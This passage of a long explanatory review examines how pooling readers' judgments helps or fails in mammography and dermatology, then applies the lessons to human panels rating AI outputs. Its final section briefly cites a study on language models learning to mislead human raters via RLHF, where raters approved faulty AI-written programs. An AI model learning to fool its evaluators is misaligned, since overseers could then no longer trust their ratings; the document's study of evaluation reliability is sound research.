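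Gommers and colleagues found a smaller benefit in routine screening. They compared random pairing with six strategies that matched readers with similar or opposite rates. The most useful strategy, pairing readers with similar false-positive rates, lowered the false-positive rate when either reader's flag counts from 4.74% to 4.50% in Sweden, from 5.76% to 5.51% in England and from 8.30% to 8.03% in Norway, without a significant change in sensitivity. This would spare roughly 2.4 women per 1,000 a further look, though some would have been cleared at consensus anyway. No strategy found significantly more cancers than random pairing, and pairing readers of similar sensitivity lowered sensitivity by two to four percentage points.

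The either-reader formula explains why similar partners flag fewer cases. Suppose two readers flag healthy women at rate *a* and two others at rate *b*. With independent errors, pairing like with like instead of mixing them lowers the average rate by

$$\frac{(a-b)^2}{2}$$

because the two readiest readers then spend more of their flags on the same women. With rates of 2% and 8%, the reduction is 0.18 percentage points. With rates of 20% and 50%, which are more typical of a test set, it is 4.5 points. Readers who all flag few healthy women leave little for a clever pairing to improve. Pairing like with like also makes the pairs differ more from one another, so a woman's result depends more on which pair she gets.

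The test-set experiment gave a larger effect for other reasons too. Its best pairings were identified from the results, so some of their advantage was probably luck on those particular cases. Gommers and colleagues point out that the experiment did not identify a strategy a programme could choose in advance. It must also have combined readings by some rule other than "recall if either flags", since specificity went up.

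Test sets and routine screening differ in more than the share of cancers. The radiologists in Wolf's test set flagged about 34% of healthy women, compared with 3.5% to 5.1% in the three programmes. A stricter cut-off in the programmes explains only part of this difference. In the bell-curve model, the curves for healthy women and for cancers were about 1.1 standard deviations apart on the test set and 2.1 to 2.5 apart in the programmes. The curves were probably closer together on the test set because Carney and colleagues chose harder images for it. The comparison is loose, because the countries and follow-up periods also differ.

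Routine screening data can't show what another pair, or a panel of nine, would have decided about the same woman, because only two people read each mammogram. In Sweden, only 58 of the 528 possible pairs had worked together often enough to be included. Test sets allow that comparison, while screening records show how readers behave when their decisions affect patients. However, the readers in those records knew that someone else would check the mammogram, and Gommers and colleagues expect that people reading alone would behave differently.

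### What escalating disagreements saves, and what it misses

Sending only disagreements to a third reader adds few readings because disagreements are rare. Pairs disagreed on 2.3% of examinations in Sweden, 3.0% in England and 5.6% in Norway, so a third reader would add about two to six readings per 100 women, compared with 100 if every mammogram had a third reader. On the mammogram test set, two radiologists would disagree on at least 18% of cases, so the same rule would add at least 18 readings per 100 cases.

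As in the two-stage scheme that Wolf and colleagues proposed, the weak point is a cancer that both readers clear. In the Dutch study, all four readers, two radiologists and two radiographers, cleared about 178 of 770 cancers. If each had missed 36% of cancers independently of the others, all four would have missed only about 13. Better readers could not have found all 178, because some tumours grow or become visible only after the screening. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports estimates that 20% to 30% of interval cancers could have been spotted on the earlier mammogram. At that rate, readers could have spotted about 36 to 53 of the 178.

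A Scottish study found some of these shared misses directly. In the GEMINI project, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*) ran an AI tool alongside the usual double reading of 10,889 women. The readers did not see its output when making their decisions. The tool flagged 1,345 women whom the routine process had not recalled. Human readers reviewed those mammograms again and recalled 55 of the women, of whom 11 had cancer. Four of the 11 had already gone to arbitration, where the arbitrators decided against recall. The other seven had not, so both original readers must have cleared them. Routine screening found 106 cancers in the same women, so shared misses made up at least 6% of the known cancers (7 of 117). The true share is likely to be higher, because the three-year follow-up for interval cancers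 is not complete.

The results of escalation also depend on who makes the final decision. In the Dutch study, radiographers alone flagged 713 mammograms. Radiologists reviewed them and referred 122 women, 36 of whom had cancer. Another 28 of the 591 women they did not refer also had cancer. The review avoided 83% of the extra referrals but missed 44% of the extra cancers.

### AI as a reader or a sorter

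Several programmes have used AI to try to reduce the number of readings. In Sweden's MASAI trial, the software scored each mammogram for risk and sent low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. It also marked suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to this scheme or to standard double reading.

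*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study that compared double reading with and without AI support. The software tagged some mammograms as normal and prompted a second look when a radiologist cleared one it had rated highly suspicious. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives figures from before and after a Danish programme adopted AI.

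The GEMINI researchers simulated using the AI tool as second reader when it and the first reader both cleared a mammogram, and combined this with the extra review described above. In England, Warren, Venton and colleagues replaced the second reader with AI in past records of 50,000 women and asked 22 readers to arbitrate the resulting cases afresh (*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 2026).

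| Study | Design | Cancers found per 1,000 women, without and with AI | Recalls, without and with AI | Effect on workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Randomised trial | 5.0 and 6.4 | 2.0% and 2.2% (interim) | 44% less reading |
| PRAIM, Germany | Observational | 5.7 and 6.7 (adjusted) | 3.8% and 3.7% (adjusted) | Not measured without AI |
| Denmark | Before and after | 7.0 and 8.2 | About 20.5% fewer with AI | 33.5% less reading |
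| GEMINI, Scotland | Live review plus simulation | 9.7 and 10.7 | 0.8% fewer with AI | Up to 31% fewer readings |
| Warren and colleagues, England | Past records, new arbitration | 7.6 and 7.8 | 4.2% and 3.9% | 50% fewer readings, 53% more arbitrations |

The MASAI recall figures come from *Augmentation or erosion*, which covers the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. At that stage, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

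MASAI is the strongest of these studies because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI support. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but the margin of error ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial aimed to rule out a clearly worse result, and it did. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

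The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Two large groups formed at random should have about the same number of cancers, so most of the 76 additional ones would presumably have surfaced later or never caused harm. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel sees a sign of genuine benefit because most were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Results from later screening rounds would help settle the question. The trial also cannot separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from that of marking suspicious areas.

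The evidence from PRAIM is less secure. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and detection differed by 17.6% only after statistical adjustment for that choice. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a difference of about 8%. The prompts for a second look led radiologists to recall 541 women, of whom 204 had cancer. Some of those women might have been recalled anyway because of the other reader.

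Replacing one reader with AI gives smaller gains in detection. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250. Warren and colleagues found no significant difference in detection, and possible gains disappeared at arbitration. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32% of the interval cancers and 34% of those found at the next screening round three years later, while two human readers had flagged 15% and 13%. After arbitration, the figures were about 9% and 8% with AI, and 6% for each with two human readers.

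The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. They may have had reason to doubt the AI, because it had not marked the tumour correctly in 36 of the 84 cases with a known tumour location. But in 24 cases it had marked only the tumour.

The same arbitrators also turned down about 26 of the 352 cancers that the clinics had originally found with two human readers. They knew their decisions would not affect any patient, which may have made them less careful. Still, arbitrators can reject a cancer that one reader spotted.

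Replacing the second reader with software halved the number of ordinary readings, but arbitrations rose from 3,449 to 5,283. They rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22% at the one that also arbitrates recalls both readers agreed on. If each arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, as Warren and colleagues assumed, the total time saved is about 40%. These figures leave out the 8.7% of women whose mammograms the software could not process, which two people would still have to read.

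## Which cases gain from pooling and which do not

Most of the panels described so far did better than a single reader but worse than the binomial formula predicts for independent errors. The members of a virtual group never met, so they cannot have persuaded one another. They made the same mistakes because they looked at the same images, some of which mislead more people than others.

### How uneven difficulty produces shared errors

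A case's *difficulty* is the share of readers who judge it wrongly. Imagine a set of images with three levels of difficulty, in the same proportions among cancers and healthy cases:

- Easy cases make up 60% of the set, and 98% of readers judge each one correctly.
- Middling cases make up 25%, and 75% of readers judge each one correctly.
- The remaining 15% are *majority-wrong cases*, which only 35% of readers judge correctly. Kurvers and colleagues call such cases "wicked", and cases that most readers get right "kind".

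A reader picked at random is right on 82.8% of this set and wrong on 17.2%. If errors were independent, two random readers would both be wrong on 0.172², or 3.0%, of cases. But a case of difficulty *d* misleads both of them with probability *d*², and the average of *d*² over the set is 7.9%. In general,

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = \bar{d}^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(d)$$

where the first term is the square of the average difficulty, and the second, the variance, measures how much difficulty differs from case to case. Errors are independent only if the variance is zero, meaning that every case is equally hard. In the example, once one reader has made a mistake, the chance that another makes it too rises from 17% to 46%.

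*Wisdom of the Crowds & Group Decisions*, a page from Miguel Eckstein's vision laboratory at UC Santa Barbara, lists some causes of such shared errors. A tumour may lie at an awkward angle or behind other tissue, which makes it harder for everyone who views that image to see.

Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, make a similar point about Condorcet's theorem, whose independence assumption requires that only the truth connects the jurors' votes. Jurors in a courtroom, and members of many expert panels, instead share a body of evidence that may be misleading. For radiologists, this evidence is the mammogram.

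### What voting does to each kind of case

The table shows the results for the imaginary set as the panel grows. The last column is for readers who are also right 82.8% of the time but make independent errors.

| Readers, voting by majority | Easy cases right | Middling cases right | Majority-wrong cases right | All cases right | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 75.0% | 35.0% | 82.8% | 82.8% |
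| 3 | 99.9% | 84.4% | 28.2% | 85.2% | 92.1% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 89.6% | 23.5% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | 95.1% | 17.2% | 86.4% | 99.0% |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 98.3% | 11.3% | 86.3% | 99.8% |
| Very many | 100% | 100% | 0% | 85.0% | 100% |

Pooling adds almost nothing on easy cases, because one reader already gets them right. Nearly all of the improvement comes from cases of middling difficulty, where readers often make mistakes but most of them are right. On cases that most readers get wrong, voting overrules the minority who had the right answer, so larger panels do worse.

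If a share *p* of readers judge a case correctly, adding two readers to a panel of *n* (an odd number) changes the chance of a correct majority by

$$\binom{n}{k}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^{k}\,(2p-1), \qquad k=\frac{n+1}{2}$$

As with three readers, the last factor makes the change a gain when *p* is above one half and a loss when *p* is below it. The middle factor is largest when readers are evenly split. It shrinks as the panel grows, and it shrinks fastest for cases far from an even split. In the example, the middling cases are further from an even split than the majority-wrong cases, so their gains shrink faster than the losses on the majority-wrong cases. Accuracy therefore peaks at eleven readers, then gradually falls towards 85%.

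The formula also implies that, for a panel of any size, pooling raises accuracy on a case that 60% of readers get right by exactly as much as it lowers accuracy on a case that 40% get right. Adding readers can therefore change a panel's decisions on particular patients without changing its average accuracy.

### Why the gains level off near nine readers

Wolf and colleagues saw little improvement beyond nine radiologists, and the Max Planck Institute put the limit for skin lesions at around ten readers. The example behaves similarly. With nine readers, the panel gets 95% of the middling cases right, so getting the rest right would add only 1.2 points to overall accuracy, while getting every majority-wrong case wrong would subtract 2.6 points.

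With independent readers, accuracy also levels off as the panel grows, but close to 100%. The panels of radiologists gained clearly less from extra members because cases differ in difficulty. With a different mix of cases, accuracy would level off at a different panel size, so nine or ten readers is not a rule for other tasks. The studies also cannot show whether very large panels get worse. In the example, accuracy falls by only 0.1 points between nine and fifteen readers, far too little to detect with a few dozen cancers.

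Kao and Couzin found a stronger version of this effect in their theoretical work on animal groups, where accuracy was often highest in small groups. Kao's explanation, as reported by Government Executive (2017), is that some information reaches every member and some reaches only a few, and in a large group the common information dominates the decision. A small group is more random, so the less common information sometimes determines the outcome. In the example, three readers are right 28% of the time on a case that most readers get wrong, because at least two of the three sometimes come from the better-informed minority. With fifteen readers, that minority seldom makes up most of the panel.

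The philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) draw a similar conclusion in *Jury Theorems* about Condorcet's claim that huge groups are almost never wrong. They argue that the theorem's two premises, independence and competence, are in fundamental tension. In the three-level example, the readers' errors are independent on any single image, but on some images the readers do worse than a coin toss. The readers are competent on average across all images, but at that level their errors are no longer independent.

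### Signs of majority-wrong cases in real readings

Most pooling studies of skin lesions and mammograms report gains averaged over a whole set of images, so the evidence on how voting affects easy and hard cases is mostly indirect.

In the 2019 analysis by Kurvers and colleagues, readers who agreed more often with their colleagues were more accurate only on kind cases, which are those most readers get right. Choosing panel members by agreement therefore does not help on the cases where voting does harm.

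Kurvers and colleagues could sort the cases only because they knew the true diagnoses. In practice, the split of the votes offers a clue. Lee and Lee (2017), in *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions*, compared the size of the majority with its accuracy in nine sets of decisions. One set contained the 108 skin lesions and 40 dermatologists described earlier. For those dermatologists, the best-fitting curve was

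$$P(\text{majority right}) = \frac{\theta^{\beta}}{\theta^{\beta}+(1-\theta)^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta = 1.68$$

where θ is the share of readers on the majority side. By this formula, a 60% majority is right about 66% of the time, an 80% majority 91% of the time and a 95% majority 99% of the time. Majority-wrong lesions therefore exist, mostly among the lesions that split the dermatologists, but there were few of them, since the dermatologists often agreed strongly. With pattern analysis, the majority was right about every melanoma, so any majority-wrong lesions were benign.

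Other subjects gave very different curves. On trivia questions, some of them misleading, a majority needed about 65% of the votes to be as reliable as a coin toss. Experts predicting which of two fantasy football players would score more needed about 80%, and even when nearly unanimous they were right only about 60% of the time. A strong majority is good evidence in dermoscopy because it has been found to usually match the pathology report, and any new task needs the same check.

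There is also evidence that a case's difficulty depends partly on the image. In *Using Radiomics-Based Machine Learning to Create Targeted Test Sets* (Tao, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2023), two groups of radiologists, 20 from an Asian country and 16 from a Pacific one, read the same 60 mammograms of dense breasts. The researchers measured each case's difficulty as the share of the group that misread it, and trained a program to predict difficulty from measurements of the breast's overall texture and brightness.

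For healthy women, the program separated the hardest third of cases from the easiest third with an average AUC of 0.90 for the Asian group and 0.75 for the Pacific group. For missed cancers, the AUCs were 0.66 and 0.73, based on only 15 or 16 cancers per group. The program did well partly because the researchers left out the middle third of cases. Even so, the radiologists' false alarms were clearly not random.

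An image that is easy for one pool of readers can be misread by most readers in another. *Look how far we have come*, a review of an international training programme for mammogram readers, reports that radiologists from lower-income countries missed 55% to 75% of small star-shaped masses and distortions of the breast tissue. Radiologists from high-income countries had most trouble with discrete masses and patches of uneven density, but missed only 31% to 37% of them.

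If every cancer in each category had the category's average miss rate, a majority vote of five radiologists would miss 59% to 90% of the first kind and 18% to 27% of the second. Pooling would then make one group of radiologists less accurate on its hardest cancers and the other group more accurate. The review suggests this difference arises because many patients in the poorer countries arrive with advanced cancer, so radiologists there rarely see small ones. Training or a more mixed panel would help radiologists find more of those cancers than adding readers from the same pool would.

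### Calcifications: two readers with little to combine

Pooling adds little accuracy in some cases because hardly any reader can tell the answer from the image. *Comparison of independent double readings and computer-aided diagnosis (CAD)* (2006) describes a test of such cases. Ten radiologists separately judged 104 mammograms with clusters of tiny calcium deposits, 46 malignant and 58 benign, and said whether they would recommend a biopsy. Doctors had already biopsied every cluster, so the set left out those that looked plainly harmless.

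| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 74% | 32% |
| Two radiologists, three different fixed rules | 59% to 89% | 50% to 13% |
| Two radiologists, disagreements always resolved correctly | 89% | 50% |
| One radiologist with a computer aid | 87% | 42% |

The fixed rules for combining two readers raised sensitivity only by lowering specificity, or the reverse. A single radiologist would make the same trade-off by changing the cut-off for a biopsy. Combining the radiologists' confidence ratings improved that trade-off slightly, but the improvement could be due to chance.

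Radiologists reading alone recommended biopsy for 74% of the malignant clusters and 68% of the benign ones, so their recommendations did little to distinguish the two. Pooling would have gained only slightly more if their errors had been independent. At these rates, two independent readers would have a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 10% if either could order a biopsy, and 55% and 54% if both had to agree. The actual figures were close, at 89% and 13% under the first rule and 59% and 50% under the second.

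In principle, a large panel could separate cases that 74% of readers would biopsy from cases that 68% would, by recommending a biopsy only when more than about 71% of its members favor one. But getting both error rates down to 5% would take roughly 650 readers with independent errors. A large panel deciding by simple majority would send nearly every woman for a biopsy.

The third row of the table shows the best possible result for any scheme that consults someone only when two readers disagree. The researchers assumed that consultation always led to the right answer, and specificity still reached only 50%, because both radiologists wanted a biopsy for the other half of the benign clusters. A single reader using the computer aid came close to this limit, presumably because the aid provided information that the radiologists were not using.

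Despite this result, two radiologists are sometimes better than one. In the test-set experiment with 16 radiologists mentioned in the discussion of pairing, random pairs did improve on single readers (Brennan, Ganesan and colleagues, *Benefits of independent double reading in digital mammography*).

### Lesions that most readers never look at

Most readers may also miss a cancer because few of them happen to look at it. *The wisdom of crowds for visual search* (Juni and Eckstein, 2017) compared judging whether a faint target was present at a known place in an image with searching for a target that could be anywhere in it. The participants were undergraduates, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked, according to *The (Extra) Eyes Have It*, UC Santa Barbara's announcement of the study.

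When the researchers averaged people's confidence, pooling helped more in the search task than in the task with a known location, and more than the standard theory predicted. Majority voting did worse than averaging. People see fine detail only at the centre of their gaze, and the participants did not search the whole image. Those who looked straight at the target were usually very confident that it was there. The others tended to answer that it was absent, and could easily outvote the few who had seen it.

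Suppose that 30% of readers happen to look at a small tumour and 95% of those flag it, while the rest flag it only 5% of the time, the same rate as for healthy images. A single reader then finds the tumour 32% of the time, and a majority vote of five readers finds it only 19% of the time. If two flags out of five are enough, the panel finds it 51% of the time and flags 2.3% of healthy images, compared with 5% for a single reader. Averaging the readers' confidence can do even better, because one near-certain "yes" may outweigh four unsure "no" answers.

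The students were not radiologists, and Eckstein said the next step was to test the idea on modern three-dimensional medical images. But radiologists' misses fit the idea to some extent. Chen, Dong and Gale (2014), in *Are abnormalities missed in the PERFORMS self-assessment scheme*, analysed three rounds of a British test for breast screeners, with about 700 readers and 120 difficult cases per round. Readers missed 16% of the malignant cases, reporting 11.5% as normal and 4.1% as benign, so in over 70% of the misses the reader reported nothing abnormal. The reports don't show where readers looked, so some of those readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it.

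Other missed cancers could not be caught by any panel, because they are not visible on the images. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a 2026 review, reports that nearly half of missed breast cancers are visible in hindsight on earlier images. Pooling can help only with those, and even that share overstates how many a panel could catch, because a tumour is much easier to see when one knows where it is.

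### What a lower quorum rescues, and what it costs

Requiring fewer flags can catch a cancer that only a minority of readers see, but whether this helps depends on how many readers flag the same healthy image. It works well for Juni and Eckstein's kind of target, because few people flag the same spot by mistake. It works less well in the three-level example, where most readers also misjudge some healthy images. The table gives the results for a panel of nine.

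| Flags needed, of 9 | Majority-wrong cancers found | All cancers found | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (majority) | 17% | 86.4% | 13.6% |
| 4 | 39% | 90.6% | 18.3% |
| 3 | 66% | 94.9% | 24.9% |
| 2 | 88% | 98.2% | 33.3% |

Lowering the requirement from five flags to three lets a panel find two thirds of the cancers that most readers miss, instead of one sixth, but it also nearly doubles the false-positive rate. Most of the added false alarms are moderately difficult healthy cases that a majority would have cleared. The healthy images that mislead most readers were already false alarms under the majority rule.

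Whether requiring three flags instead of five is worthwhile depends on how common cancer is. In screening, where five in 1,000 women have cancer, the change finds 0.4 more cancers and recalls about 110 more healthy women, or about 260 for each extra cancer found. In a clinic where a quarter of the lesions are malignant, it causes about four extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

Low quorums, such as flagging a woman when either of two readers does, add fewer false alarms in working screening programmes, because readers there flag few healthy women. If five in every 1,000 women have cancer, Gommers and colleagues' estimates for Sweden, England and Norway imply that the either-reader rule adds 30 to 60 flags for each additional cancer it finds. Consensus meetings then clear many of those women.

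A very large panel could lower its quorum to find more cancers without adding false positives. In the example, at least 35% of readers flag each cancer, and at most 25% flag each healthy case, except for the images that mislead most readers. A huge panel with a quorum of 30% would therefore find every cancer, with a false-positive rate of 15%. A majority vote would have the same false-positive rate but miss 15% of the cancers. However, this result requires hundreds of readers and a gap in the flag rates that real images probably do not have. If 35% of readers flag a subtle cancer and 35% flag a harmless shadow, no quorum can separate the two.

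Confidence might distinguish readers who recognise the cancer from those fooled by the shadow, if the former are surer. In Juni and Eckstein's *Flexible human collective wisdom*, groups gradually gave up the majority rule and followed any minority who were highly confident that a signal was present. Groups that did this better made more accurate decisions. However, those groups decided jointly, so the finding may not apply to separate readings combined by a fixed rule. Rinner and colleagues' skin images do not test this either, because the researchers inferred confidence from answering time.

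*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes another way to find a well-informed minority. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Risk Frontiers illustrates it with the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say Philadelphia and expect others to agree. Those who know it is Harrisburg also expect most others to say Philadelphia, so "Harrisburg" comes up more often than predicted.

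In one test of the method, dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant. Across all its tests, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than the popular vote, but this total does not show how much it helped with skin lesions. If the few readers who see a tumour that most overlook expect everyone else to see it too, their high predictions of agreement can cancel out their votes.

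## What the diagnostic studies suggest for panels that rate AI outputs

Companies and researchers also hire people to judge AI outputs, and they often combine the judgments by vote. Here the item is a written answer, a program or a conversation, and flagging it means judging it wrong, harmful or otherwise unacceptable. Sensitivity is the share of bad outputs flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of good outputs flagged.

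### What the ratings are for, and how many people give them

Developers use some ratings to train the AI system itself. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a batch of outputs, and developers train a *reward model* to predict those ratings. The developers then adjust the AI system so that its outputs earn high predicted ratings. If the raters share a bad habit, the reward model can learn it and apply it to outputs that no person reads.

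Other ratings measure how good a system is. For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, physicians wrote criteria for a good answer, and an AI grader checks answers against them. *InclusionMed* (2026) draws on a related test, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases, each with its own criteria from physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied 41,180 HealthBench criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. An AI model did all the grading. In an earlier check against 6,200 physician grades, the model scored 0.707 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

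Companies also use ratings to check safety. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors. Some wrote ideal replies to people in distress, and others rated the safety of different models' replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and judged that the newer model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than an older one.

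Usually only a few people rate each AI output. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that three to five raters per item is common, and that researchers usually merge their answers into a single label. Physician panels can be even smaller. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, each on whether an AI answer met one criterion. For 94.1% of the answer-and-criterion pairs, exactly two physicians gave a judgment, so there was no majority when they disagreed. In the DICES dataset, a rare exception, 123 people all rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety.

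### How often raters agree

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest in design to the diagnostic ones. Five AI models answered 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Physicians marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained, without discussing the answers with each other. All ten physicians rated the answers to 200 of the questions. For the rest, two physicians rated each set of answers, and the tenth physician joined if any answer lacked a majority.

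Three other studies asked people for different kinds of judgment. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged points from AI-written reviews of research papers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), three raters looked for answers in which an AI model had wrongly agreed with the user. In *SocialArena* (2026), three raters gave preferences using four labels.

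| Study | What raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Philipp and colleagues | Whether a medical answer is correct | Two physicians agree on 84.1% |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether a health answer meets a criterion | No disagreement on 77.5% |
| OpenAI | Whether a reply to a person in distress is desirable | 71% to 77% |
| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | Whether a review point is correct | Two scientists agree on 87.6% |
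| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | How important the point is | Two scientists agree on 59.3% |
| *From Preference Data to Personalization* | Whether the answer wrongly agrees with the user | All three raters agree on 90.6% |
| *SocialArena* | Which label fits the rater's preference | All three raters agree on 39.2% |

People agree more about facts than about importance or taste. Agreement percentages are hard to compare, though, because some agreement comes from chance. Physicians accepted 77% of the HealthBench pairs. Two physicians who each accepted 77% at random would disagree on 35% of them. The actual disagreement rate was 22.5%, which is moderately better than chance (a kappa of about 0.36).

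Raters are most likely to agree by chance when flaws are rare. In *BenchBench* (2026), two people checked 146 test questions written by AI models for fatal flaws and agreed on 97.3% of them. But between them they flagged only five questions, and they both flagged only one of those. Harmful outputs are also rare in ordinary use, so a high percentage of agreement is weak evidence that raters spot the same ones.

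Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of disagreement. Physicians were about equally strict, and the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion explained 15.8%, leaving 81.8% for the particular case. They interpret this remainder as judgment noise, but it also includes real differences in quality between answers, because their model has no term for the individual answer. Based on the 22.5% figure, disagreement on the same case accounts for about three fifths of all the variation.

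The physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and were divided over borderline ones, though part of that pattern is a result of arithmetic. Missing information mattered more than medical uncertainty. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, 13.4% of cases in which the medical question had no settled answer, and 13.2% of cases with neither problem. An organiser can therefore reduce some disagreement by giving raters a fuller description of the case, which costs less than adding raters.

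Raters on other panels differ more in strictness. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), three raters found 54%, 52% and 70% of the same AI answers appropriate. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), four physicians agreed moderately on whether AI-written health summaries were relevant, but not at all on whether the summaries' claims were justifiable. The researchers attribute the disagreement to each physician's own threshold.

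### Reliable is not the same as right

Studies that average several raters' scores often report the reliability of the average. If two raters' scores have a correlation of ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\,\rho}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho}$$

In an example from *PainterBench* (2026), the reliability of drawing ratings rises from 0.39 with one rater to 0.84 with the average of eight. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts scored case answers from AI models and doctors, and the reliability of their average ranged from 0.748 to 0.940. By the same formula (Spearman-Brown), one such expert has a reliability of about 0.37 to 0.76.

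These reliability figures predict how closely another panel of similar people would match the first. They do not measure accuracy, because a mistake that all the raters share raises reliability just as a shared correct judgment does. Measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answer independently of the raters.

For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer collected 300 articles, 150 by human journalists and 150 by AI models, so they knew the correct answer for each. They asked people to judge whether a human or an AI had written each article. Five raters who often used AI for writing judged all 300, with no feedback.

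| Who decides | AI-written articles caught | Human-written articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, worst to best | 59.3% to 97.3% | 12.0% to 1.3% |
| One rater, on average | 86.9% | 5.6% |
| Majority of five | 99.3% | 0% |
| Majority of five, if errors were independent | 99.2% | 0.1% |

The last row is calculated from the five raters' individual rates. The panel matched it on both kinds of error, which none of the pools of dermatologists and radiologists did. One rater caught only 16.7% of the articles from a newer model and none of those that the researchers had also edited to sound human, but the other four outvoted that rater. The panel made its only mistake when the three raters who relied most on vocabulary and sentence structure all missed the same AI-written article because they found too few of those clues in it.

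Four other people, who seldom or never used AI for writing, caught 56.7% of the AI-written articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human-written ones. A majority vote of five such people with independent errors would catch about 62% of the AI-written articles and still flag more than half of the human-written ones. A larger panel can sometimes replace expertise, as the non-expert crowds did on skin images, but only if its members can tell the two kinds of case apart at least a little better than these four could.

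Russell's task probably suits voting unusually well, since an article contains many clues and each rater can rely on different ones. Voting is poorly suited to the task in Wen and colleagues' study, in which ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged whether AI-written programs were correct. The students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with the truth, as determined by a full set of automatic tests, but 0.63 with one another's. If their errors were independent, the correlation between two students would be about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. They were evidently approving many of the same faulty programs. This may be because they tested too little, since people checking a program in an earlier pilot wrote an average of 2.4 tests, all simple enough for a faulty program to pass.

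The German physicians fall somewhere between. One physician agreed with the majority of the other nine on 88.3% of answers and with a single colleague on 84.1%. If the ten were equally accurate and their errors were independent, 84.1% agreement between pairs would mean that each was right about 91% of the time, and each would also agree with the majority of nine on about 91% of answers. The observed 88.3% is lower, which suggests that some answers divided the whole panel. Each physician also had the flashcard's own answer as guidance, which probably raised agreement and would have led them to share any error in it.

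### Practices that carry over

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that clinicians checking an AI judge first rate the same cases without seeing its score or one another's ratings, and that researchers fix the rule for resolving disagreements in advance. Philipp's physicians worked this way. None of the studies of AI outputs above compared separate ratings with ratings made after discussion, so the evidence for keeping raters apart comes from medicine, where virtual groups did better than single readers without any discussion.

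Using an odd number of raters has more direct support. In Philipp's study, two physicians left 2,770 of 18,000 answers (about 15%) without a majority, and adding a third physician settled 91.6% of those. As when breast screening programs escalate disagreements, an answer that both physicians misjudge gets no further review. In the studies of skin, breast and spine images, most of the accuracy gain came from the first few extra raters, but none of these studies measured accuracy on AI outputs with one, three, five and seven raters.

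Researchers disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on more ratings per item or on more items. To compare two AI models, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) favours fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports more stable rankings when raters saw each document once than when they saw half as many documents twice. Pandita and colleagues simulated comparisons between a good model and one with 30% of its responses scrambled. To detect the difference in accuracy, they needed 40 raters per item on the DICES conversations but only one on a set of social media comments. They recommend using more raters than usual.

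How many judgments each output needs probably depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know which of two models is better on average can let individual mistakes cancel out over many items. A safety team deciding whether a particular reply is harmful needs several judgments of that reply, and its task is the one that resembles diagnosis.

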